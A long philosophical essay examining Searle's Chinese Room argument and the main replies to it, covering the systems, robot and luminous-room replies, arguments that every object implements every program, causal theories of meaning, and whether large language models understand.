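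Penrose expands the gym to the size of India. He finds it very implausible that carrying out the program would produce a "disembodied" understanding that does not affect the consciousness of the person doing it. Many readers will share his reaction. But in a crowd that size, each person does so little that he would notice nothing whether or not the whole understood Chinese, so his noticing nothing is not evidence for either view. The original room is better for Searle here because one man does everything.

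In 2005, Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply by experiment. His participants learned the arithmetic of a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which sums and products always stay within the set. Addition works as it does on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, where three hours after 4 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 4 plus 3 is 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so a participant would see something like "E and D give C", and did not tell the main group what the letters stood for. The participants started with a printed table of rules and eventually knew them by heart, as Searle's operator does.

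Kaernbach's participants mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters meant. To look for hidden knowledge, he compared their pattern of reaction times with that of a control group who knew the meaning. The two patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach traced the similarity to the demands on memory and to priming, in which one item speeds up the response to another. Neither requires any grasp of meaning, so the similarity did not show that the first group were doing arithmetic without realising it. He found no trace of hidden understanding.

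The experiment supports Searle's claim about the operator, since people evidently can follow rules from memory without learning what the symbols mean. It is much weaker evidence about virtual minds. Cole expects a second mind from a program that can hold a conversation about its own height and breakfast, and a table of letters is nothing like such a program. Kaernbach also looked for knowledge in his participants, whereas a virtual mind would be distinct from them.

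### How far to trust the operator and our intuitions

Most of these critics accept that the operator understands no Chinese. Hauser thinks Searle has not justified even this. He accuses Searle of moving from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", much as Descartes moved from clearly imagining that he existed without his body to concluding that he could exist without it. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but the operator's situation is not normal. Copeland also complains that Searle treats the operator's denial as infallible without arguing that it is.

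The operator's behaviour, as well as his own report, is evidence that he doesn't understand Chinese. He cannot translate the Chinese story, say what it is about, or point to a hamburger when he sees the symbol for one. If someone sent in a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he would look up the correct reply and stay in his chair. It would be strange to say that he understands Chinese, even unconsciously.

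We can be much less sure about the system than about the operator. If someone asked it in Chinese whether it understood, it would answer yes, but the thought experiment does not allow us to rely on that answer. We are left with a feeling that a man with some paper is not the kind of thing that could understand Chinese. Searle found the idea that the system understands so implausible that he was embarrassed to answer it, and said that only someone in the grip of an ideology could believe it.

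Block objected in 1980 that Searle's argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think". He argued that evidence can override intuitions, and that we may have to change our concept of understanding if some robots turn out to belong to the same natural kind as human beings. A natural kind is a group whose members share an underlying nature. People once counted whales as fish, and changed their minds when biologists found evidence that whales had more in common with other mammals. Block's point shows that our intuition about the room could be wrong, but we would need a successful theory of understanding to show that it is.

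One reason to distrust the intuition is that the room would be extremely slow. Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. If he is right, the slow room might lack intelligence while a fast computer running the same program had it.

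The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different use of speed, borrowing an example from Paul and Patricia Churchland. Someone waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The waves from his magnet oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Pinker thinks that Searle has likewise slowed down the mind's computations until people no longer recognise them as understanding. This would explain why the intuition that the system understands nothing could be mistaken. But physicists have independent evidence that light is an electromagnetic wave, whereas Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding is a kind of computation.

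Maudlin disagrees with Dennett and thinks that a system could think and be conscious even if it were extremely slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Searle's question is about understanding, not speed of thought. If we met extraterrestrials who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

Maudlin's argument is stronger, and the claims of strong AI further support it. The same program can run quickly or slowly, so if a fast machine understands and a slow one does not, running the program is not enough for understanding. A defender of strong AI who relies on Dennett's answer has therefore given up the view that Searle attacked. Pinker's appeal to speed avoids this problem, because he can say that the slow room understands too and that we are bad at recognising it.

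### What the operator's ignorance can refute

How much all this damages strong AI depends on what its defenders think does the understanding when the program runs, and they have not always been clear about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the title of a 1978 article by Schank attributed understanding to the computer, while the text attributed it to the program.

If defenders of strong AI say that whatever carries out the program thereby understands Chinese, the operator's ignorance refutes them, especially once he has memorised everything and nothing else is left to carry it out. Their position can be read this way because Searle defines strong AI as the view that the computer itself has a mind, and in his story the operator is the computer.

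Defenders of the systems reply can say that the understanding belongs to a system that includes the operator, or to a system that has become part of him. On the first version, his ignorance counts against them only if a whole cannot understand anything that one of its parts does not. On the second, it counts against them only if a part cannot understand anything that the whole does not. Searle has not given a good argument for either principle.

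If defenders of the systems reply claim only that running the program creates a mind that understands Chinese, the operator's ignorance is not evidence against them. They must give up the claim that the computer itself is that mind, and they still need evidence for the mind besides its conversation. To refute them, Searle has to show that a running program contains nothing from which any mind, the operator's or another's, could get the meaning of a symbol.

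## Is a running program only syntax?

Searle's critics can say that running a program for Chinese creates a mind, even though the operator does not know what the symbols mean. To rule this out, Searle relies on his axioms that programs are purely formal and that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. But "program" can mean a list of instructions or the activity of a machine that carries them out, and the axioms may be true only of the list.

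### Recipes and cakes

Hauser relied on this distinction when he pointed out that a program stored on a disk does not think. According to *Computational Implementation* (2016), computational models have no location in space or time and do not interact causally with anything, unlike the physical systems that implement them. Dennett suspects that some people find Searle's conclusion obvious because they confuse it with the trivial truth that a program lying on a shelf does nothing, though he assumes Searle does not make this mistake.

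David Chalmers wrote a parody of Searle's argument that depends on the same distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Cakes are crumbly.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
4. Therefore following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

A recipe is not crumbly, but a cake made by following it can be, so it is a mistake to infer that a product lacks a property because its instructions lack it. In the same way, a program might have no meaning even though the states of a machine running it do.

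Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, also held that a computer running a program is more than syntax. In 1988 she pointed out that the operator is a conscious agent, whereas a computer's processor is not. The operator looks at a shape, finds the rule for it and follows it. In an electronic computer, one transistor changes state and causes others to change, without anything reading the symbols. By asking us to take the operator's place, Searle makes us picture a reader puzzled by meaningless marks, who has no counterpart in a computer.

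Dennett holds that programming an object means reorganising the conditions under which it passes from one state to another, and he thinks this is exactly what could give something a mind. He also doubts that programs are purely formal. He says a program is only a pattern "as inert as wallpaper" unless something determines how a machine will respond to its marks.

Georges Rey adds that the symbols a program manipulates can have meanings even though the program does not mention those meanings. For example, the rule for alphabetizing a list of names refers only to letters, but the names on the list are still names of people. Searle would answer that they are names only for those who can read them.

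The parody shows that a program's being formal does not by itself imply that whatever runs the program is merely formal. But a recipe, unlike a program, specifies ingredients. A cake recipe includes flour and butter, which make the cake crumbly, and someone who uses sand has not followed it. Engineers could in principle run a program on transistors or beer cans because it does not specify a material. If the program guarantees understanding, as strong AI claims, the understanding has to come from something that the transistors, the beer cans and the operator have in common.

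### What every machine running the program shares

A machine has many causal properties besides those that make it run a program. In 1980, Searle considered these irrelevant because the same program could always run on another machine that lacked them. If electronic computers understood Chinese because of their electric currents, a computer made of water pipes could run the same program without understanding Chinese, and strong AI would be false. According to Searle, the program's only causal power by itself is to produce its next stage when the machine is running.

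This prevents defenders of strong AI from appealing to anything special about silicon. They have to accept that water pipes running the program would understand Chinese too, which many people find hard to believe. But Searle has also conceded that producing the program's next stage is a causal power, and every machine that runs the program has it. These machines all share a vast pattern of causes and effects that a printed copy of the program lacks.

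Searle denies that this pattern is enough for understanding, but he cannot prove this from the definition of "syntax". He needs a case where the pattern exists without understanding, and he offers the operator and the water pipes. Those who think the whole system understands deny that either example is such a case. So Searle's argument from the axioms still depends on our judgement about the room.

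### The luminous room

In their 1990 exchange with Searle in *Scientific American*, Paul and Patricia Churchland questioned whether anyone could know without empirical research that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. They used the magnet in the dark room to make this point, and Pinker borrowed it to make his point about speed. In Searle's retelling of the analogy, he jumps to a conclusion as the person with the magnet does. He shuffles symbols in a room, finds no understanding, and decides that meaning cannot consist in syntax. On this analogy, later research may show that meaning is syntax, just as it showed that light is electromagnetic radiation.

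Searle replied that the comparison fails because physicists explain light entirely in causal terms. Electromagnetic radiation has effects that physicists could discover, but there is nothing similar to discover about 0s and 1s, since their only relevant properties are abstract and already known. He argued that if the Churchlands mean something abstract by "syntax", it has no physical powers and cannot produce anything the way radiation produces light. If they mean the physics of the machine, the comparison works, but any understanding would come from the hardware, which is irrelevant according to strong AI.

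But the Churchlands could mean the pattern of causes and effects that all machines running the program share. This pattern exists only while something is running, so it isn't abstract, and it doesn't belong to any one kind of hardware. We also don't know everything about it in advance, since someone can know every rule of a complicated program and still have to run it to find out what it will do.

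Searle agreed that a big enough Chinese gym might have mental features that none of the men in it has, but he said this would have nothing to do with computation, because one man alone could do any computation that the gym can. Strong AI would be false if those features depended on something the lone man lacks. But if he and the gym share the pattern that matters, a defender of strong AI will say that his work produces the features too.

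The luminous room is still only an analogy, and the Churchlands had no theory of how a pattern of causes amounts to a meaning.

### Can symbols get their meaning from one another?

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, has proposed that syntax can be enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his "syntactic semantics" as the view that understanding is a special kind of syntactic structure in which symbols such as Chinese words are linked to concepts, which are themselves symbols in the system. On theories of this type, a computer state might represent kiwis because it has links to "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. "Flightless" might get its content from links to "not" and "able to fly", and so on, until the network works like a mental dictionary.

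Logic lends this view some support. Given "all kiwis are birds" and "no birds are fish", a machine can derive "no kiwis are fish" from the shapes of the words alone. The rule it uses never leads from truths to a falsehood. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, describes the hope, inspired by such results, that the semantics would follow automatically if programmers got the rules of proof right.

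But these rules are reliable because they work whatever the words mean. If "kiwi" meant violin, "bird" meant musical instrument and "fish" meant fruit, the derivation would be just as good. The rule book with four rules has the same weakness, since it could be about hamburgers or trains. A larger network excludes some readings. If it also contains "kiwis lay eggs", "kiwi" cannot mean violin as long as "lay eggs" keeps its usual meaning. But "lay eggs" is also a string of symbols that someone could reinterpret.

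Rapaport could reply that people are in the same position, because their concepts also consist of states in their heads linked to other such states. Searle would then have to explain what else gives human thoughts their meaning. Many philosophers think that thoughts about kiwis get their meaning from causal links with actual kiwis, but this would be a reason to connect the machine to the world, not to say that relations among its symbols are enough.

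### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle's objection about stomachs depended on the idea that observers are free to choose which program a thing is running. He built a new argument on this idea in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association in March 1990. He said the Chinese Room had shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics either. Pumping blood is an intrinsic feature of hearts because they do it whatever anyone thinks about them, but Searle denied that computing is intrinsic to the physics of anything.

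Searle began with Turing's definition, on which a computing machine writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer contains no actual 0s or 1s, only voltages that engineers have agreed to count as such. They could have used almost anything else. Ned Block had described a computer whose switches consist of cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested pigeons trained to peck in the right order. Defenders of computationalism enjoyed these examples, but Searle thought the examples should have worried them. No one claims that you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer, on the standard definition, needs only states that someone can label with 0s and 1s.

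If labelling a thing's physical states is enough to make it a computer, everything is a computer. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, such a wall would understand Chinese. Mallah agrees in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* that computationalists cannot accept this result and need to restrict the ways a program can correspond to a physical thing.

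The philosopher Preston distinguishes the argument about the wall from one that Searle considered more fundamental. Searle thought that syntax would exist only relative to an observer even if a stricter definition of computation kept walls from running WordStar. He compared computers to chairs. People might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but these could function as chairs only for someone who used them that way.

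### A machine with two states

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more detailed argument that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine defined by a list of states and the rules for moving between them. Putnam's example switches between two states, A and B, once a minute, so in seven minutes it goes through the sequence ABABABA.

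To show that a rock does this too, Putnam divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. The rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. He can therefore let A stand for all the rock's states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for its states during the other three. With these labels, the rock also goes through ABABABA.

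Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that a machine has to do more than go through the right sequence once. On his account, a physical system implements an automaton if its states, inputs and outputs can be mapped to the formal ones so that the following is true for every rule of the automaton. If the system were in a state and received an input that map to those in the rule, this would cause it to enter a state and give an output that map to the rule's result. The condition covers even rules that never come into play and inputs that the system never receives.

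A lamp with a push button makes a simple example. It has two states, off (A) and on (B), and four rules:

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | press | B |
| A | no press | A |
| B | press | A |
| B | no press | B |

Suppose the lamp is off at first, and its next four inputs are press, no press, press and press. It goes through the states ABBAB. Now suppose someone taps a wall at the moment of each press, and that each tap counts as a press. Let w1 to w5 be the wall's physical states at the five stages. If w1 and w4 count as A, and w2, w3 and w5 count as B, the wall also goes through ABBAB, with the same inputs.

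But suppose the first tap had not come. The lamp would have stayed off, as the second rule requires. If taps don't affect how the wall's molecules move, the wall would still have gone into w2, which counts as B, and so would have broken the rule. If taps do affect the molecules, the wall would have gone into some other state that the mapping doesn't label. One could label that state A, but it would then have to lead to the right states after every later tap or pause, and there is no reason to expect that. The lamp obeys all four rules, but the wall only matches the record of one run, in which the second rule never came up.

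Chalmers admits that cleverer labels can get around some of this. Any object implements an automaton without inputs if it contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it. Inputs make such implementations harder to find, but they can still occur when a device records all its inputs. Chalmers imagines one machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another that does a long calculation to check whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. If someone adds a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it counts as implementing the second under his definition, although it does none of the calculation.

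He therefore turned to automata whose states have many parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and must change in the right way in response to the others. Very few physical systems meet this requirement for a complex program. Every user of a word processor already has the main idea, because saying that a computer is running WordStar implies that a different letter would have appeared if the typist had pressed a different key. The new definition is therefore less suspicious than it may seem, given that he revised it until it excluded the wrong objects.

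Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, defends a weaker conclusion than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input, and that this is enough to show that no one can explain feelings or visual experiences functionally. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle of Maudlin's. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a currently idle part of a machine. The machine would respond differently to some inputs, but it is hard to believe that the block could change what the machine is experiencing.

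This is a serious problem for a computational theory of consciousness, but less serious for a computational theory of understanding, because understanding a language partly means being able to respond to things nobody has said yet. A recording of one side of a Chinese conversation does not understand Chinese, and a good reason for saying so is that it would continue in the same way whatever the other person said.

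### Is syntax in the eye of the beholder?

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports three replies to Searle from 2002. Block argues that whether something implements a program depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances, which Searle overlooks, and denies that our interpretation alone makes something a computer. The philosopher John Haugeland argues that complex symbols require definite processes of writing and reading. A computer can store a letter and retrieve it later, but nothing writes or reads the patterns that Searle finds in his wall. Searle infers that syntax must be relative to an observer because physics does not define it. Rey objects that physics does not define kidneys either, yet something can be a kidney without anyone interpreting it as one.

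These replies are convincing about the wall. But Searle had already said in his address that a stricter definition, which took account of causal relations among a program's states, would probably exclude the wall. He also allowed that someone might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a text editor running on his computer. He denied only that the pattern would be a computation unless someone treated it as one.

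Searle considered the objection that simple parts can take the place of an interpreter. To multiply six by eight, a computer might add six to itself seven times, and it might add by applying very simple rules to 0s and 1s. Dennett had argued that tasks this simple need no intelligent agent inside the machine. Searle answered that someone still has to interpret the voltages as 0s and 1s.

A defender of strong AI can accept Searle's use of the word "computation" and still say that the causal pattern produces the mind. Searle would reply that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material it occurs in. That is true, but the pattern can still explain what the material does. The shape of a key has no causal powers apart from those of the metal, yet it explains why the key opens the door, and a plastic key with the same shape might open it too. The dispute is over whether minds depend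 on a pattern in this way or on a particular material, and calling syntax observer-relative does not settle it.

*Searle's Wall* (2013) argues that Searle's account is incoherent because it implies that nothing computes, not even a personal computer. Searle would reply that personal computers do compute, relative to the people who use them.

### Brains, walls and the original argument

In 1980 Searle wrote that the brain is of course a digital computer, "since everything is a digital computer". In 1990 he said that the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense. The two remarks are compatible if he meant in 1980 only that one can describe anything, brains included, as running some program. Both times, he thought that such descriptions do not help explain how brains produce minds. In 1990 he added that there is no further fact for scientists to discover about whether the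 brain is a computer.

Searle's later view is harder to fit to the Chinese Room. He admitted that he had originally assumed that computers have a syntax, and called this a mistake. If it was a mistake, an electronic computer has in itself only circuits and voltages, and he can no longer argue that it has no semantics because it has only syntax. The computer does have physical causes, and Searle leaves open whether materials other than brains could produce thought.

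In Searle's later view, a person who consciously follows a program's rules, as the operator does, really is running it, whatever observers think, while an electronic computer only behaves as if it were following rules. In 1980, however, he had inferred that Schank's computer understands nothing because it has nothing that the operator lacks. If the two run programs in such different senses, the operator's failure to understand Chinese is weaker evidence that the computer understands nothing.

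Searle can avoid these difficulties by granting only for the sake of argument that computers have a syntax. The Chinese Room would then show that computers could not understand by virtue of their syntax even if they had one, and the later argument would show that they do not have one intrinsically. But this leaves him without an answer to an opponent who thinks understanding comes from the causal pattern in the machine, whether or not anyone calls that pattern syntax.

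## Does the argument turn on syntax and semantics, on intentionality or on consciousness?

Searle would say that a running machine lacks something a Chinese speaker has, even if it has whatever causal pattern its defenders think is needed. Over thirty years he described what was missing as intentionality, as semantics and as consciousness. He believed that these belong together, but many of his critics think a machine's state could be about hamburgers even if the machine felt nothing. An objection can therefore defeat the argument about meaning but not the argument about consciousness, or the other way round.

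### What Searle said was missing

All five propositions in the 1980 abstract are about intentionality. In the article itself, Searle writes more often about understanding, and near the end he says that a computer's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". He hardly mentions consciousness, but does so when he allows that a different chemistry might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it".

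Searle's axioms of 1984 and 1990 are about semantics. In his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, he said that the Chinese Room rests on a simple logical truth about syntax and semantics, and that minds have "intrinsic mental content". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed in 2010 to have shown that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The encyclopedia adds that the original argument does not directly support this wording.

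As early as 1979, however, Searle wrote that he believed only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional states, though he admitted that he did not know how to demonstrate this. He did not make this belief a premise in his 1980 paper. A reader could accept everything in its abstract and still think that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand no language.

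### The robot reply

At Yale, where Schank worked, Searle heard an objection that concedes more than the systems reply does. Its defenders agree that a computer shut up in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. People know because they have seen or eaten hamburgers, or heard about them from others who have. The defenders propose putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and letting the program control the robot as it walks about, hammers nails, eats and drinks. They say such a robot could learn words as a child does and would understand them.

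Searle answered that the robot reply tacitly abandons the idea that thinking is only a matter of handling formal symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot where, without knowing it, he receives some symbols from the camera and hands out others that work the motors. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the camera's signals arrive as digits on a ticker tape. Suppose the tape reads 0110 and the operator, following the rule book, responds with 1001. A hamburger has come into view and the robot's arm has picked it up, but the operator has only looked up one number and copied out another. He still does not know the Chinese word for "hamburger", and Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states at all.

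The robot reply may not give up strong AI. Dennett quotes Searle's later definition of strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program *and the right inputs and outputs* would have a mind. If the right inputs are just the right shapes, a camera adds nothing to the theory. But if they have to be signals that come from hamburgers when the story is about hamburgers, the robot reply is a version of strong AI.

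Dennett asked in 1980 what would happen if the robot's body were Searle's own. Searle answered that it would depend on the rules. If one of them told him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant and begin to learn Chinese. But one could also write the rules so that he could never guess. The philosopher Tim Crane later argued that an operator who memorised the rules and then acted among Chinese people would probably come to realise what the symbols mean. These points concern what the operator might learn, whereas the robot reply is about the robot. If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it could see, it might answer "my old friend", while the operator, asked the same thing in English over the telephone, would say that he could see four walls and a lot of instruction books.

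Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who developed the computational theory of mind, defended the robot reply in his comment on Searle's 1980 article. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough to give a machine the beliefs of the brain's owner. The machine would also need the right causal connections with the things its beliefs are about. Nobody knew what the right connections were, but Fodor thought that a connection running through a little man in the robot's head was not one of them. He objected that Searle had inferred from the failure of this one connection that every connection would fail.

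Fodor is right about the inference, but he may have conceded too much. A hamburger in front of the camera leads to 1001 at the motors every time, as reliably as if a wire ran through the room. People can see even though the cells of the optic nerve do not understand the signals they carry. If symbols get their meanings from their causes, nothing in the causal chain has to know those meanings. A defender of the robot could therefore say that the operator is a good link and that his ignorance is irrelevant.

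In a later exchange with Searle, published in 1991, Fodor now argued instead that a machine runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with no person in between, so the operator is not running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism of his argument and complained that Fodor had given no reason for it. Searle's position is more convincing. A person who follows Turing's chess instructions on paper is running a chess program in the ordinary sense, and it would be strange to deny this just because he has to read the instructions first.

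### How a state could be about a kiwi

Fodor wrote a great deal in the 1980s and 1990s about what the right connections might be. He worked within what Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, call information-theoretic semantics. On this view, the content of a word or thought consists only of causal or lawful relations between words or brain states and the world. In 1981, Hilary Putnam illustrated the idea with a brain floating in a vat, wired to a computer that feeds it a virtual world. The brain might produce the sentence "I am a brain in a vat", but Putnam argued that its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it has never had anything to do with them.

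It is harder to say which causes count. Suppose a stoat hunts kiwi chicks at night. One of its brain states, K, usually occurs when a chick is nearby and makes the stoat pounce. But wind in the ferns can sound like a chick and cause K too, so that the stoat pounces on nothing. The fact that chicks cause K is therefore not enough to make K mean "chick". If K meant whatever caused it, K would mean "chick or wind", and the stoat would never be mistaken.

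Fred Dretske's solution was that K means what it has the function of indicating. While the stoat was learning to hunt, K came to control its pouncing because K indicated chicks. When the wind sets K off, K fails to perform that function. Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use K. Pouncing in response to K has fed stoats only when there was a chick, and those successes explain why they still do it, so K is about chicks even if most occurrences of K are false alarms. Fodor wanted a theory that did not depend on history. In his view, the wind causes K only because chicks do. If chicks stopped causing K, the wind would stop causing it too, but chicks would still cause K even if the wind never did.

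None of these theories requires neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a state that represents kiwis could belong to a brain, an electronic computer or a hydraulic system. The system also does not have to know that its states mean anything. If one of these theories is true, a robot could have states that are about hamburgers, and Searle could not refute this by working inside the robot and reporting that he was not aware of what those states were about.

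Yet the same theories support what Searle says about programs. On these theories, the symbols in the operator's four-rule rule book would be about hamburgers if they were connected in the right way to cameras in a restaurant, and about trains if they were connected in that way to cameras at a station. The program is the same in both places, so it cannot by itself settle what the symbols mean. This gives Searle his third axiom without relying on a judgement about what it is like to sit in the room. Rapaport and others who think that symbols can get their meaning from one another will reject this argument. But a program is also not enough for meaning on some theories that combine relations inside the system with relations to the world, such as one that Block proposed in 1986.

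A weakness of causal theories is that listing K's causes seems to leave its meaning open. Every chick the stoat caught was also food and a small warm animal, so K might mean any of these.

### Programs that learn from text

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room as useless because a program that could pass the Turing test was so far beyond the technology of the time that it was science fiction. Large language models, which learn to continue text from enormous quantities of writing, have made this objection look dated. They produce many pages of text that may surprise their developers, whereas SAM's answers could rarely surprise Schank's group, who had written its scripts by hand.

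This progress does not help the case for strong AI, because an operator could in principle carry out a language model's arithmetic on paper and produce a Chinese sentence without understanding it. A model's statements about its own understanding do not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes ChatGPT answers from 2024 that explain the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", state that ChatGPT understands English, and then accept that Searle's argument applies to it. People have often written both that computers understand and that they do not, so a program trained on their writing could be expected to produce either answer.

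Language models do change the question of causal connections. A model trained only on text has never had a camera, but the people who wrote "hamburger" in that text had ordered, cooked or dropped one. Most English speakers have never seen a live kiwi, yet their word "kiwi" still refers to the bird because they learned it through a chain of speakers that leads back to someone who had. Perhaps a model's states can refer to kiwis through the same chain.

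Dretske's and Millikan's theories raise a difficulty here, because on them what a state represents depends on its function. Training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, so its states would most obviously have the function of indicating text, not birds. But keeping track of facts about kiwis is a good way to predict what people write about them, and further training can reward answers for being true or useful as well as likely. A causal theorist could reasonably defend either view of a model that has only ever received text. If the model also receives pictures, or controls a machine that moves about, its case is much more like the robot's, and the causal theorist has less reason to deny that it refers to anything. None of this supports the claim that the program is enough, because these arguments all depend on where the text and pictures came from.

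### Borrowed meaning

Some of Searle's critics pointed out that the Chinese characters in the room already have meanings, whether or not the operator can read them. Searle replied by distinguishing original intentionality, which he usually calls "intrinsic", from derived intentionality. The sentence "Es regnet" means that it is raining only because German speakers use it to say so, and its intentionality is derived from theirs. A person's belief that it is raining is about rain without anyone having to interpret it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle explained that he was asking whether running a program could produce original intentionality. The room's answers have only the meaning that Chinese readers give them.

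The distinction answers the critics who appeal to the meaning of the characters. It also explains why people so easily credit machines with beliefs, since a calculator's display does mean something to its owner. Searle goes on to say that a computer's symbols have only the meaning that someone outside gives them, but this does not follow from the distinction. It is true of the uninterpreted symbols in a logic class, but the states of a working machine have causes, and some philosophers think that the right causes give a state content without any interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which is still of Turing even if someone takes it for a photograph of another man. Similarly, if a robot prints "I am now in the clock-room" because of where it is, the sentence is about that robot, even if a reader thinks it is about a different one.

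Searle could say that a photograph of Turing is just an effect of his face, as a footprint is an effect of a foot, and that neither is about anything until somebody looks at it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that all causes produce meaning. Dretske tried to answer it by requiring a history as well as a cause.

Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not really add; people use them to add. In his view, a state has real content only if natural selection or learning has given it the function of carrying information. If lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person, this "Swampman" would walk and talk like the original. On Dretske's theory, though, he would have no beliefs, because he would have no past. His states would be like counterfeit banknotes that are identical to real ones but worthless because of where they came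 from. Most machines would be in the same position. But a machine that had learned to recognise hamburgers might have the right kind of history, and then its states would be about hamburgers without anyone's help.

Searle and Dretske both deny that programming a machine is enough to give it thoughts, but they would presumably disagree about these two cases. Swampman has an exact copy of a human brain, with all its causal powers, so Searle should say that he thinks. The machine that learned has no brain, but it does have a history. If Dretske is right, a silicon machine can have original intentionality, which some things made of flesh, such as Swampman, lack.

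Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, holding that all intentionality is derived. On his view, to call something a believer is to adopt a way of predicting what it will do, and if this works for a machine, the machine has intentionality in the only sense there is. In *Fast Thinking* he concludes that Searle's premise about minds having mental contents is false, given what Searle means by it. In a well-known example of Dennett's, the owners of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters move it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Whether its internal state now means "quarter" or the local coin depends on what people use it for, and Dennett sees no deeper fact about it. He thinks human thoughts are in the same position, since natural selection built our brains for certain purposes, much as engineers built the drinks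 machine.

Dennett's claim that human thoughts derive their meaning from natural selection damages Searle's argument less than it seems to. A sentence gets its meaning from people who have thoughts. If those thoughts also get their meaning from something else, that source must have meaning to give, and natural selection has no thoughts. Dennett can reply that a history of selection creates purposes although nobody intended them. But then human intentionality does not come from another mind, so it is not derived in the way that the intentionality of "Es regnet" is. Dennett's position really amounts to denying that people have special inner access to what their thoughts are about.

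The symbols in the room have derived meaning, but we can't infer from this whether anything else in the room, or in a robot, has meaning of its own. On Dretske's account that depends on history, which the operator is in no position to report on, whereas Searle thinks it depends on consciousness, which the operator can report on.

### Does a thought have to be conscious?

Searle holds that every intentional state must be at least potentially conscious. Someone who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is in France, but she could become conscious of that belief. He regards a brain process that could never become conscious as just a brain process. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, he wrote in 1992 that the mind consists of qualia, or subjective conscious experiences, "right down to the ground".

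In the early 1990s Searle offered an argument for this requirement. Whenever people think about something, they think about it in a particular way. A thirsty man may want water without wanting H2O, even though they are the same stuff, because he has never heard of H2O. Searle argued that neither the man's behaviour nor his neurons, described from outside, can determine which of the two he wants. It must therefore depend on how things seem to him, or would seem to him if he were conscious of his desire. The stoat raises the same problem, since its pouncing doesn't determine whether K means "chick" or "food", and Searle thinks that every theory based only on causes will face it.

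He has found a real gap in causal theories, but it is not obvious that consciousness fills it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical person who hears the question "What is 5 plus 7?" and answers "12", while having the conscious experience of being asked for 10 plus 14. If experience fixed meaning, she understood a different question and got it wrong. Most people would say that she understood the question and had an odd experience. Anyone who agrees has to explain meaning partly by how people use words, not by experience alone.

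Terry Horgan accepts the link between intentionality and consciousness and considers it the real lesson of the Chinese Room. In 2013 he wrote that original intentionality requires inner states whose felt character is itself about something. David Chalmers also thinks the argument comes down to consciousness, but he offers this as a diagnosis of Searle. He wrote in 1996 that Searle began by attacking the intentionality of machines, but that Searle's later writings make clear that the issue was consciousness all along. Dennett had made the same diagnosis more harshly in 1987, accusing Searle of confusing the claim that one cannot get meaning from syntax with the claim that one cannot get *awareness* of meaning from syntax. The operator is not aware of any Chinese meanings, but Dennett says that Searle never considers whether there could be meaning without awareness.

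A computer scientist who commented on the original article suggested a good test of this diagnosis, in which the operator follows a program that simulates a person with a vague anxiety. It is very hard to believe that the operator, or the whole room, would feel anxious. This reaction is just as strong as the one to the Chinese story, even though a vague anxiety has no intentionality for the room to lack. The commentator added that people do not much mind hearing that a computer knows something, but find it harder to accept that it believes something, and much harder that it loves or feels pain. All or nearly all of these states are about something, but the later ones involve more feeling, so our intuitions about the room seem to depend on how much feeling a state involves.

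Searle had said in 1979 that he thought intentionality required a capacity for consciousness, so he was not simply confused. But Dennett is right that the operator's report shows a lack of meaning only if meaning requires awareness, and Searle did not argue in 1980 that it does.

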